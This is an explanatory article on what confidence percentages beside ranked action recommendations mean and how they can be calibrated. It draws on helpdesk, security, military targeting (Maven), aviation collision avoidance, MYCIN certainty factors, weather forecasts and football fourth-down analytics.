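# Confidence scores on ranked action recommendations: what they mean and whether they can be calibrated

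## What operators are shown: ranked actions with numbers beside them

An action recommendation system is software that takes a description of a situation and produces a short list of possible actions, with the top recommendation first. Helpdesks, computer security teams and military headquarters all use such systems. Many show a number beside each action, usually a percentage labelled "confidence". In some products, "92%" means that the action works about 92 times in 100, which is how most people will read it. In many others, the number measures something else, or the vendor has never published a check of it against results.

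Take an invented case. A security analyst gets an alert about an employee's laptop, which an intruder may have broken into. The screen offers this:

- Isolate the laptop (cut its network connection): 92%
- Reset the user's credentials (new password, all sessions closed): 85%
- Keep watching: 40%

Success means that the security team contains the intrusion within 24 hours.

The analyst is the *operator*, the person who sees the recommendations and decides what to do. Each line is a *candidate action*, one of the options the software compared, some of which it may have left off the list. A *score* is any number the software uses to rank candidate actions, whether or not it is a probability. The *displayed confidence* is the number, band or colour the operator sees beside an action. It can be the same figure as the score, but a designer can also sort by one quantity and display another, or turn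 the score into a word.

The *outcome* is what people later observe to have happened, judged by a rule fixed in advance. Suppose the analyst isolates the laptop and the suspicious activity on it stops, but the next morning the intruder is active on a second machine. This is a failure under the 24-hour rule, but without a rule one colleague could call it a failure and another a success because the laptop is safe.

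### A helpdesk list with percentages

The software company Rezolve documents the plainest public example of a percentage beside a ranked action, a helpdesk panel called *Next Best Actions*. The panel is a stack of cards with the highest-confidence suggestion on top. Each card has a title, such as "Assign to L2 Hardware Support" (the second-line team for hardware faults), and a badge, such as "92% confidence". Opening a card shows a short paragraph of reasoning, the notes, fields or past tickets behind the suggestion, and a one-sentence recommendation. The software refreshes the list when someone creates a ticket and each time the ticket changes, so the percentage on a badge may change within minutes.

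No suggestion takes effect until the operator acts. Rezolve presents this as a protection against wrong reassignments caused by bad suggestions. It protects only to the extent that the operator can tell bad suggestions from good ones, and the badge is one of the few things on the screen they can use to judge.

Rezolve says its suggestions draw on the text of the current ticket, the customer's own stored documents, and past tickets, with resolved tickets counting most. For example, if 14 similar tickets all ended with a transfer to the hardware team, the software bases its suggestion on that history. Rezolve does not explain how the software gets from such a history to "92%". Fourteen out of fourteen is 100%, so if the two examples belong together (they may not), the badge is not simply the share of similar tickets that ended with that action. Rezolve says the list is ordered by how confident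 the AI is that each action "will help", but it does not define helping or report any comparison between badges and what later happened to the tickets. The 14 transfers show what earlier staff did with such tickets, but not that another action would have done worse.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-known military example is the Maven Smart System, a US Defense Department platform built by the data company Palantir. It merges satellite images, drone video, radar, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly forces into one map-based display. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) classes it as an AI-enabled decision support system, which is software that uses several AI tools to gather information, tailor it to each user's role and help carry out the decision. In the paper's example of tailoring, an officer directing artillery gets a prioritized list of likely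 threats and a suggestion of which units are best able to engage them.

Maven's core functions are generating targets, matching munitions with them and assessing the damage after a strike, according to Defense One (2026). The ranking of actions is part of the matching step. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, describes a recommendation algorithm that can propose and rank assets for a given strike, meaning aircraft, gun batteries or other units that could carry it out. The user picks a detected target, compares the assets in the area by time to strike, distance and fuel, and chooses one. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects in the same window.

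Cameron Stanley, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed these steps in public in March 2026. A few mouse clicks turned a detection into an entry on a target board, and the software then proposed courses of action and the best asset for the target. Notes on the video in Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI* record on-screen details that Stanley did not read out. The user could set the criteria for the match, including time to target, fuel and munitions, and the top match appeared with a time to target of 4 minutes 23 seconds. The notes contain one percentage, "Destroyed >95%", which comes from the damage assessment after the strike and does not measure confidence in the choice of asset beforehand.

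Neither CSIS nor DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, which also covers the demonstration, mentions a confidence percentage beside the ranked assets. The public evidence therefore suggests that Maven shows a ranking and some physical quantities, but no confidence score. That evidence is thin. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the demonstration did not show the platform's full scope. The Pentagon declined to answer DefenseScoop's questions, citing operational security, and Palantir referred them back to the Pentagon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), an earlier study based on interviews and a visit to an exercise, left out details of the system as unfit to publish while it was in operational use. How the algorithm weighs a minute of flight against a tonne of fuel is not public, nor is any record of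 how often the top-ranked asset turned out to be a good choice.

Maven does contain other rankings and, probably, other confidence scores. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can use it to list targets and rank them by strategic importance. Its computer-vision models draw a yellow box around possible targets in live video, and models of that type can commonly attach a confidence score to each label. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call such estimates "often dubious", since a classifier can report a wrong label with high confidence. Even a sound estimate would only help establish whether the object in the box is a missile launcher, not which unit should fire at it or whether any should.

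Officials do publish figures on speed and staffing. CSIS credits Maven with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before Maven. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that Stanley put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, and that another Pentagon official, James Mazol, said the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. The staffing figure is older and comes from exercises. Probasco found that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, could match the performance of a cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target, which is one every 3.6 seconds, though presumably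 spread over many people.

These figures count strikes, staff and minutes, so a system that always ranked the second-best aircraft first could produce the same ones. They matter for display because an operator working at that pace has little time to check why a list is ordered as it is. The operator's role is also shrinking. The journalist Katrina Manson, interviewed by Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, said that people had stood at six points in the decision loop. According to her reporting from 2023 and 2024, with Maven, computers replaced them at three of those points and left them supervising at a fourth. A human commander still made the final decision to strike.

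### Forms of display

Designers have settled on a few ways to show operators how strongly the software recommends an action, and each leaves out some information.

A percentage, the most complete-looking format, doesn't show what it measures or how it was calculated. It also doesn't show how much evidence supports it, since 92% looks the same on a badge whether it comes from 14 past cases or 14,000. Some vendors explain part of this. Fullview, which sells an automated agent for customer support, describes its score from 0 to 100 as the agent's own estimate of the probability that it will give a complete, correct and fitting answer on a topic. This definition specifies the event being predicted, but Fullview keeps the exact formula private, partly to guard against manipulation and partly for competitive reasons, so a customer would have to test the score without knowing how it is calculated.

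Bands replace the number with a word, and the word depends on where the vendor drew the lines. Triage Warden's *Confidence Scoring*, the guide to a tool for sorting security alerts, reserves "High Confidence" for 0.9 and above. In Anava's *Confidence Tuning*, written for detection software, "High" begins at 75%. Neither product was built for the laptop list, but running its three figures through both sets of cut-offs gives this:

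| Candidate action | Percentage | Triage Warden's bands | Anava's bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the laptop | 92% | High (green) | Very High |
| Reset the user's credentials | 85% | Moderate (yellow) | High |
| Keep watching | 40% | Very Low (red) | Very Low or Low |

The 40% is on the boundary between two bands, and Anava's published ranges include it in both. An analyst who switched from one tool to the other would see the credential reset go from "Moderate" to "High" even though nothing about the laptop had changed. Within a single tool, bands hide differences between scores in the same band and exaggerate small differences across a boundary. In Triage Warden, 71% and 89% look alike, while 89% and 91% look different. The labels also have everyday meanings that may not fit the numbers. Anava describes its top band as "Almost certain", but an action that succeeded 92% of the time would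 fail about one time in twelve.

Colour has the same faults as bands and is also ambiguous. Triage Warden uses a red badge for very low confidence, but on most security screens red means danger. An analyst in a hurry could read a red "keep watching" as a warning that watching is dangerous, when the software may only have had little evidence for the recommendation.

Rank order alone avoids false precision but hides how far apart the options are. The laptop list would look the same if its three numbers were 12, 11 and 10. An operator can't tell a clear winner from a near tie, or a good option from the least bad of a poor set. Maven's public screens partly address this by showing minutes, distance and fuel next to the candidates. Unlike many percentages, these quantities have a meaning everyone knows, and an operator can check an estimate of 4 minutes 23 seconds against a clock.

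Operators are least likely to notice a hidden threshold, a cut-off below which the software shows nothing. Such thresholds are common in software that recognises objects. IBM's *Confidence score* describes a minimum that the user sets for visual inspections, so that the software filters out detections below it. Rhombus's documentation gives the example of a security camera that reports a person only at 95% or above, and explains that a stricter threshold gives fewer wrong identifications but more missed ones. On a list of actions, the loss is harder to see. With a cut-off at 50%, "keep watching" disappears, and the analyst sees two ways to intervene with no sign that the software had compared them with waiting. An empty list is worse, because it can mean either that nothing is worth doing or that four options scored 49%.

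A threshold can also determine which cases reach a person. One of the rules that Triage Warden offers its customers escalates a case to an analyst when confidence in the verdict falls below 0.6, and another quarantines the email instead. Under the escalation rule, the software uses the score to select cases before any operator sees it, and the analyst gets mainly the cases on which the software did badly.

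How much weight the analyst with the laptop should put on the 92% depends on three questions. The first is what the number measures. It could be the chance that isolating the laptop leads to containment within a day, the share of earlier analysts who isolated similar laptops, or just the output of a formula that runs from 0 to 100. The second, if the number is meant as a chance, is whether about 92 in 100 such cases end in containment. The third is whether analysts who see the number make better decisions than those who see only the list.

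## How the scores are computed

The 92% beside "isolate the laptop" can measure different things, depending on how the software computed it. There are six main ways to compute such a score, and scores produced in different ways aren't comparable.

| Procedure | Unit | A higher number means |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on past choices | Share, 0 to 1 | Operators chose this action more often in cases like this |
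| Ensemble vote | Share of models | More of the models agree on this action |
| Similarity | None, usually scaled 0 to 1 | The case looks more like a past case, or like the action's description |
| Weighted sum of criteria | Points | The action does better on the things the designer gave weight to |
| Expected value | Reward points, often negative | The average result is better, by the designer's own measure |
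| Hand-set rule strength | Whatever scale the experts used | An expert thought the link was stronger |

None of these is automatically the chance that the action will work, though a designer can set some of them up to estimate it.

### Past choices and votes

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories. When the categories are actions and the labels record what past operators did, the program learns to predict which action an operator would take.

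Microsoft's Copilot Guided Response recommends ways to contain security incidents. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes its design in unusual detail, and *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) still cites it as an industry-scale example. The software converts each alert into a long row of numbers, compresses the row to about 40 numbers, and trains a random forest on the alerts for which customers recorded a remediation action. A random forest is a collection of decision trees (here 100 to 400), each grown on a different random sample of the records. Each tree estimates how likely each action is, and the forest averages the estimates.

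The score for an action therefore estimates the probability that operators chose that action, given a case with these features. Microsoft includes the customer's identity as a feature so that the model can learn each security team's habits. Two companies with identical alerts can get different scores for isolating a laptop if one team isolates readily and the other prefers to reset passwords.

In Microsoft's tests, 99% of the actions the models recommended matched the action on record (precision), and the models found 62% of all recorded actions (recall). The recommendations agreed closely with analysts' decisions, but a model would also score higher by copying any mistakes the analysts habitually made.

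The forest's output may not even match the share of analysts who took the action. During training, Microsoft tries a setting that gives rare actions extra weight, which pushes their scores above their real frequency. Microsoft then keeps the version with the best macro-F1, which is calculated from the actions the model picked, not from their scores.

Other ensembles count votes. If 46 of 50 models pick "isolate the laptop", the score is 92%. This score measures agreement between models that were usually trained on the same records, so an error in the records can make all 50 agree on the wrong action. The score is also coarser when there are fewer models. With five, it can only move in steps of 20 percentage points.

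### Similarity, and IBM's mixed list

To compute a similarity score, software turns each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how alike two embeddings are. A common formula is cosine similarity, which treats the embeddings as vectors and divides their dot product by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Copilot Guided Response uses embeddings to show an analyst up to five similar past incidents, and Freitas and Gharib report that Microsoft's security experts judged 94% of its suggestions relevant. A similarity score of 0.94 between two incidents doesn't mean there is a 94% chance that the suggestion is relevant.

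IBM's *Action recommendation* describes three kinds of score that Instana, which monitors companies' software and suggests fixes when something breaks, puts into one list. The first compares the new event with events named in customers' policies, which are standing instructions to run a certain action under certain conditions. The second compares the event's text with each action's name, description and tags. The third is based on the action's success rate when engineers ran it on past occurrences of the same event. Instana sorts the scores into Low, Medium and High, and leaves the Low ones off the list. A policy whose conditions match the event automatically gets High confidence and goes to the top.

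An engineer who sees "High" therefore can't tell whether the action has usually worked, whether its description resembles the alert, or whether a colleague once wrote a policy. Only the success rate is based on outcomes. IBM also tells customers that they can raise an action's text score by improving its description and adding better-matching tags. These edits may well help the right action surface, but they could also move an action from Medium to High without changing what happens when someone runs it.

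### Points and rewards

A weighted sum rates each action on several criteria, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results:

score(a) = w₁x₁(a) + w₂x₂(a) + … + wₙxₙ(a)

Suppose the designer of the laptop list rates each action from 0 to 1 on speed, low disruption to the employee's work, and safety, meaning how little risk remains afterwards. The last two columns show the scores under two sets of weights, with the weights listed in the same order as the criteria.

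| Candidate action | Speed | Little disruption | Safety | Weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | Weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the laptop | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Reset the user's credentials | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Keep watching | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

With the second set of weights, isolating the laptop falls from first place to last, although the facts about it are the same. Neither set is wrong, and a hospital that can't do without a laptop in the middle of a shift might choose the second. But displaying the score of 0.82 as "82%" would be misleading, because the score doesn't measure how often anything happens. Maven may also use weights to match aircraft to targets, though its formula isn't public.

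Weighted sums treat the merits of each action as known. An expected value allows for chance: it multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds these up. Software can estimate it by simulating an action thousands of times and averaging the results. It can also use reinforcement learning, a family of methods that learn from rewards which action to take in each situation. The standard quantity there is the action value, Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from taking action a in situation s and choosing well from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

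Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

R is the immediate reward, T is the probability of moving to each next situation s′, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The sum runs over all next situations, and the maximum over the actions available in each. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) describes the calculation, which starts with every Q at zero and applies the equation repeatedly to update the values.

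Aviation has used both physical quantities and action values to choose recommendations. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) compares TCAS, which airliners carry today, with ACAS X, its designated successor. TCAS projects a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to respond, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance from the other aircraft. It then picks the mildest manoeuvre that keeps a minimum separation, 400 feet in their example. These distances, like Maven's flight times, are easy to check. But the rules are hard to improve, because the effects of a small change on collision risk and false alarms can be difficult to predict.

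ACAS X compares action values instead. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) explains that the system's designers compute the action value, Q, in advance for every manoeuvre in every situation on a grid of positions and speeds. They load the resulting table onto the aircraft, and in flight the system recommends the manoeuvre with the highest value. The values are in reward points, which let the designers weigh the danger of a collision against the nuisance of a needless alert. The pilot receives the recommended manoeuvre and never needs to interpret the points.

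The meaning of the points also depends on the situation. When two other aircraft are near, the system needs a single score for each manoeuvre. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes either adding a manoeuvre's scores for the two aircraft or using only the worst score. Suppose climbing scores −1 for one aircraft and −8 for the other, while descending scores −6 for both. Adding the scores favours climbing (−9 versus −12), but using the worst score favours descending (−6 versus −8).

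Even with a single threat, an action value combines the chance of success with the penalties for failure and for the action itself. Suppose the designer deducts 100 points for failing to contain the intruder, 10 for the work lost by isolating the laptop and 3 for resetting the credentials. If isolation succeeds 92% of the time, its value is −(0.08 × 100) − 10 = −18. If the reset succeeds 85% of the time, its value is −(0.15 × 100) − 3, which is also −18. The two actions tie, although isolation is seven percentage points more likely to succeed. Q is a success probability only if the designer gives a reward of 1 when the stated outcome occurs and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and the simulation reproduces the true probabilities.

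### MYCIN's certainty factors

Long before these systems, designers asked experts for numbers and wrote them into rules. The best-known example is MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s to diagnose and treat meningitis and blood infections. Its rules had the form "if this evidence, then this hypothesis". The doctors who supplied them used phrases like "suggests" or "lends credence to", and the developers needed a way to combine such evidence. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan published their method, the certainty factor, in 1975, and it became standard in rule-based systems.

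A certainty factor (CF) runs from −1 to 1. It stands for a *change* in belief, so 0 means that the evidence makes no difference. Where P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence and P(h|e) the probability after it, the original definition for supporting evidence was

CF = (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

This is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. For evidence against the hypothesis, the denominator is P(h). When two rules with certainty factors x and y bear on the same hypothesis, MYCIN combines them:

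- both positive: x + y − xy
- both negative: x + y + xy
- opposite signs: (x + y) / (1 − min(|x|, |y|))

Factors of 0.5 and 0.9 give 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95. The formula in the third line dates from about 1977. Before then, MYCIN pooled the evidence on each side and subtracted one total from the other. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a retrospective chapter by MYCIN's developers, explains the reason for the change. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring a hypothesis to 0.999, and a single opposing rule of 0.8 then cut it to 0.199, just below the 0.2 threshold at which MYCIN disregarded a conclusion. The new formula gives 0.995 for the same evidence.

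MYCIN ranked hypotheses by certainty factors, which look like probabilities but can rank the less likely hypothesis first, as Adams (1976) showed in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*. If evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 80% to 90% and of another from 20% to 80%, the first gets a factor of 0.5 and the second gets 0.75, because its probability rose more. A doctor looking for the most likely diagnosis should still prefer the first. Adams also found that the rules for combining factors assume the pieces of evidence are independent, which restricts the numbers an expert can consistently give. If a disease has a prior probability of 1 in 11 and one finding supports it at 0.7, a second finding can have a factor of at most about 0.04, because a higher one would imply a probability above 100%.

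Heckerman (1986), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, found that the original definition also made belief depend on the order of the evidence. A belief that starts at 40% ends at 41% if a factor of 0.7 is applied before one of −0.5, but at 76% if the order is reversed. He replaced the definition with one based on the likelihood ratio λ, the number of times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Heckerman's later survey, *The Certainty-Factor Model*, shows that setting CF = (λ − 1)/λ for supporting evidence makes MYCIN's formula an exact case of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities. For example, factors of 0.5 and 0.9 correspond to ratios of 2 and 10, which multiply to 20, and a ratio of 20 converts back to a factor of 0.95.

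The same certainty factor can imply very different probabilities under the two definitions. Suppose that a disease has a prior probability of 1% and a test result supports it with a factor of 0.9. Under the 1975 definition, the probability of disease rises to about 90%. Under Heckerman's, the odds rise from 1 in 99 to 10 in 99, which gives a probability of about 9%. An unlimited number of other probabilistic definitions also satisfy the conditions Heckerman drew from the original work.

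Under every definition, the model still mishandled evidence that was not independent. Heckerman's survey gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands had died at Chernobyl. If all three reports came from one source, they should count roughly once, but the model counts each as separate evidence. An ensemble of models trained on the same records has a similar weakness.

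MYCIN still made good decisions. Adams thought this was probably because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes a 1979 experiment that supports him. Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's factor to a coarser scale. When they rounded the positive factors to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, the recommended treatment stayed the same in all ten cases. When they used only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. One drug often covers many organisms, so the treatment didn't depend much on the exact numbers, and good treatment was therefore weak evidence that the numbers were right.

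The developers also acknowledged that most of the factors mixed probability with possible harms and benefits. One rule gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in burn patients because the infection is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. Those are good reasons to treat for it, but including them in the number makes it a poor guide to how likely the infection is.

### Percentages from a softmax

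Many classifiers, including most neural networks, first produce raw scores that can be any size. To turn these into percentages, designers commonly use the softmax function, which gives each candidate action a share of the total:

share of action i = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σ exp(sⱼ/T)

Here sᵢ is the action's raw score, the sum runs over all candidate actions, and T is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature exaggerates the gaps between actions and a high one shrinks them. If the laptop list has raw scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, three temperatures give three different displays:

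| Candidate action | Raw score | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the laptop | 2.0 | 48% | 63% | 84% |
| Reset the user's credentials | 1.0 | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Keep watching | 0.5 | 23% | 14% | 4% |

Changing the temperature, a setting the analyst can't see, can move an action's score from 48% to 84% without changing the ranking. An analyst would probably hesitate at 48% and act at 84%. Unless someone has fitted the temperature to real results, the percentage reflects a choice about how to display the scores.

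An action's softmax share also depends on which other actions are on the list. Suppose the designer adds a fourth action, "isolate the laptop and email its user", with a raw score of 1.9. At a temperature of 1, isolating the laptop drops from 63% to 40%, the new action gets 36%, and the other two fall to 15% and 9%. If the software escalates every case whose top score is below 60%, it now sends this one to a person, even though nothing about the laptop or the intruder has changed.

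The drop is correct if the score is the probability that an analyst will choose that action, since analysts would split between two nearly identical options. It is wrong if the score is the probability that the action will succeed, because both versions of isolation might work nine times in ten, and success probabilities for different actions need not add up to 100%. The figures on the original laptop list, 92%, 85% and 40%, add up to 217%, so they can't be shares from a single softmax. The software must have scored each action separately or used some other formula.

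### A ranking fixes only the order

Any rule that turns larger scores into larger percentages keeps the ranking the same, as in the example with three temperatures. Infinitely many sets of percentages therefore fit the same ranked list.

In systems that learn to rank, such as those behind web search and advertising, the usual measures of accuracy consider only the order of the items and ignore the scale of the scores, according to *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022). A typical training method compares two items at a time and penalises the model by log(1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂))), where s₁ is the score of the item that should come first. This penalty depends only on the difference between the scores. As *Explain then Rank* (2024) points out, adding a constant to every score leaves popular penalties of this kind unchanged, so training with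 them does not favour one overall level of scores over another.

The overall level of the scores matters when a designer converts each score into a percentage separately. The usual conversion is the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−s)), which turns raw scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 into 88%, 73% and 62%. If a second model's scores are all 3 points lower, the same function gives 27%, 12% and 8%. Both models rank the actions identically and incur the same penalty in training, but the second model's percentages make all three actions seem like bad options instead of good ones.

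*Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* (2025) notes that ranking models often produce values that differ from the actual likelihood, and that engineers usually correct them afterwards with a second model fitted on data held back from training. *MLPlatt* (2026) adds such a step to convert a ranker's raw scores into click probabilities. Fitting the correction requires known outcomes, because different sets of percentages can produce the same order. A website records clicks within moments, but the security team has to wait up to 24 hours to find out whether isolating one laptop worked.

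## What event a confidence refers to

A probability is always the probability of some event. A designer who states only "92% confident" hasn't named the event, so no result could show the number to be wrong. Stating "a 92% chance of containing the intrusion within 24 hours" lets a security team check the number by counting how often such cases end in containment within that time. The formula behind the number doesn't identify the event, because the same random forest can estimate the probability that analysts would choose an action or the probability that the action would contain the intrusion, depending on the records it learns from.

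### Six readings of "92% confident"

An analyst who sees 92% beside "isolate the laptop" could reasonably understand it in at least six ways.

| Reading | In the laptop case | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The software identified the situation correctly | An intruder really is on the laptop | A later forensic examination |
| An expert would choose this action | An experienced analyst would isolate the laptop | Experts' decisions on the same alert |
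| This is the best action on the list | Isolating has the highest success probability of the three | Results of all three actions in many similar cases |
| The action will succeed if taken | The team isolates the laptop and contains the intrusion within 24 hours | The outcome, whenever someone isolates |
| It will do better than the alternative by some margin | Isolating beats resetting the credentials by at least 10 percentage points | Results of both actions in many similar cases |
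| The estimate would change little with more data | Another 1,000 past cases would move the 92% by less than 2 points | New data and a second calculation |

In ordinary cases, a recommendation can be correct under one of these readings and wrong under another. The software can be right that an intruder is on the laptop while isolating the laptop fails, because the intruder has already stolen a password and moved to a second machine. Experts can agree on isolation because their handbook prescribes it, whether or not it works.

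Suppose four actions have known success probabilities of 20%, 5%, 5% and 5%. The first is certainly the best on the list, or almost certainly if the probabilities are estimates. A designer could correctly label it "100%", the probability that it is the best action, or "20%", the probability that it will succeed. An operator who sees 100% may make no plans for failure, while one who sees 20% may start looking for an option that isn't on the list. "Best" can also mean either the action with the highest chance of success beforehand or the one that would have worked. If the four succeed or fail independently, there is about an 11% chance that the first fails when at least one of the others would have worked.

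Suppose the software estimates a 90.5% chance of success for one action and 90% for another, based on 181 and 180 successes in 200 past cases each. Either action will probably work, but the chance that the first is better is only about 57%. With the same half-point gap, the designer would need roughly 19,000 cases of each action to be 95% sure that the first is better. The operator's choice hardly matters, so a low confidence that the first action is "best" would be accurate but would cause needless worry.

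The percentages on the laptop list total 217%, so they can't be each action's chance of being the single best, since those chances can total at most 100%. They also can't be the shares of experts who would choose each action if each expert picks only one, but they could be if experts can pick several, such as isolating the laptop and resetting the password. The probability that the diagnosis is correct would normally be one number for the whole case, but the list has three. Each action's probability of success fits the list best, though the arithmetic can't prove that the designer meant this.

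### Likelihood and confidence in US intelligence

US intelligence agencies must keep two of these readings apart under *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from ODNI, the office that oversees them. The directive, usually known as ICD 203, requires analysts to explain both the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for that judgment. Confidence depends on the logic and evidence behind the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources.

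Analysts express likelihood with one of seven terms, ranging from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). On this scale, isolating the laptop and resetting the credentials are both "very likely" to succeed (80–95%), and watching is "unlikely" to succeed (20–45%). The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood. The National Intelligence University found from senior readers' questions that assessments combining the two had confused them.

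By that standard, "92% confidence" is a poor label because it uses the word for strength of evidence to describe what looks like a likelihood. An intelligence analyst would call a 92% chance of success "very likely" even if the estimate rested on only 14 past cases, but would probably report low confidence in that estimate.

ODNI also asks analysts to state the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, so that others can later assess their accuracy. That covers much of what a recommendation needs to state, but it leaves out the recommended action, because ODNI wrote the standard for judgments about events in general. An election forecast, for example, doesn't usually depend on what its reader does next.

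### What "30% chance of rain" refers to

A number can mislead people who attach it to the wrong event, even when the event has been defined. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, and "30%" meant a 30% chance of measurable rain or snow at any given point in the forecast area during a stated period. In *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) gave 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them students, four descriptions of the event. Only 39% chose rain at a particular point, while 56% chose rain somewhere in the area. The probabilities of these two events can differ widely. For example, if showers are certain to cover 30% of the area, the chance of rain somewhere is 100%, but the chance at a typical point is 30%.

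The same people understood the percentage itself much better. Murphy and colleagues asked two questions about it, and 90% answered one correctly and 65% the other. The most common mistake on the harder question was a minor one, thinking that a 20% chance means rain on *exactly* 2 of 10 such occasions. Using words instead of a number did not help people identify the event, and only 28% chose the right one when the forecast was "precipitation is likely today". The sample was small and unrepresentative, but the result does not support the idea that replacing a percentage with a band such as "High" would make the event clear.

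In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) tested a different ambiguity by asking 750 people in five cities whether the forecast meant rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, for 30% of the time, or in 30% of the region. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose the intended meaning, 30% of days. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, between a fifth and a third did, and the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time. The psychologist Susan Joslyn described the same confusion with time and area in the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009).

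A few people in New York and Berlin thought a 30% chance of rain meant that three in ten meteorologists expected rain. That is wrong for weather forecasts, but an analyst who interpreted a recommendation's confidence the same way could be right, because some software calculates confidence by counting its models' votes.

Official explanations were sometimes confused too. Gigerenzer and colleagues quote a website for the Italian town of Sirmione that warned readers not to take a 70% chance of rain to mean rain for 70% of the time or over 70% of the region. It then explained 70% as a 7 in 10 chance of rain *somewhere* in the region, the answer Murphy and colleagues had marked wrong.

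Such mistakes hardly affected what people did in the five-city survey. On average, people who chose the days reading would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain, compared with 54% for the time reading and 51% for the region reading. But carrying an umbrella is a familiar, low-stakes decision, and people can find a threshold that suits them without knowing what the number means. A security analyst who moves between products, or who has to weigh a 92% chance of success against the disruption of taking a laptop away, probably can't rely on habit as easily.

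Murphy and colleagues wanted to educate the public. Gigerenzer and colleagues found that people who had lived with rain probabilities for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the intended meaning (a correlation of 0.2). They recommended that forecasters state the reference class, which is the set of cases the percentage applies to. In their example, a psychiatrist told patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem, and many thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. He then began saying that three to five of every ten patients have such problems, which seemed to put them more at ease. The reference class for the laptop's 92% could likewise be all laptops, all alerts of this type, or only the cases in which this company chose to isolate.

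### Four percentages for one football play

In American football, a team on its fourth and last attempt to advance the ball has three options. It can try a field goal (a kick worth three points), punt (kick the ball away to the other team), or "go for it" (try to gain the remaining yards, losing the ball if it fails). Analysts publish recommendations, usually for the option with the highest estimated probability of winning. *Analytics, have some humility* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2023) shows several separate numbers for each option. Its example is a 2023 play in which the New England Patriots trailed the Indianapolis Colts by four points and needed three yards.

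| Option | The attempt itself succeeds | The team wins the game | Resampled models that prefer it | Coaches who would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go for it | 48% | 40.8% | 56% | 15% |
| Field goal | 90% | 39.7% | 44% | 85% |
| Punt | – | 32.0% | 0% | 0% |

Any of the four columns could be labelled "confidence". A coach who saw only each option's chance of success, or only what other coaches do, would kick. But the estimated chance of winning is slightly higher for going for it, because a successful conversion raises that chance to 49.9%, while a successful field goal, though very likely, raises it only to 40.6%.

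Brill and colleagues produced the column on resampled models by drawing games at random from the historical record, with repeats allowed, and then drawing drives (a team's spells with the ball) within each game. They built 101 datasets this way, fitted the whole decision model to each, and counted how often each option came out best. The result measures how much the recommendation depends on the particular games in the record. For this play it depends on them heavily, since the estimated advantage of going for it is 1.1 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −4 to +5. Another analyst, Ben Baldwin, had estimated the advantage at 3.6 percentage points and called the decision "strong".

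Brill and colleagues use the 56% as a measure of confidence that going for it is the better choice. It may differ from the probability that this is true because, as they point out, resampling leaves out errors that all the models share. For example, their data record the distance to go in whole yards, although a few inches and a full yard can give quite different forecasts.

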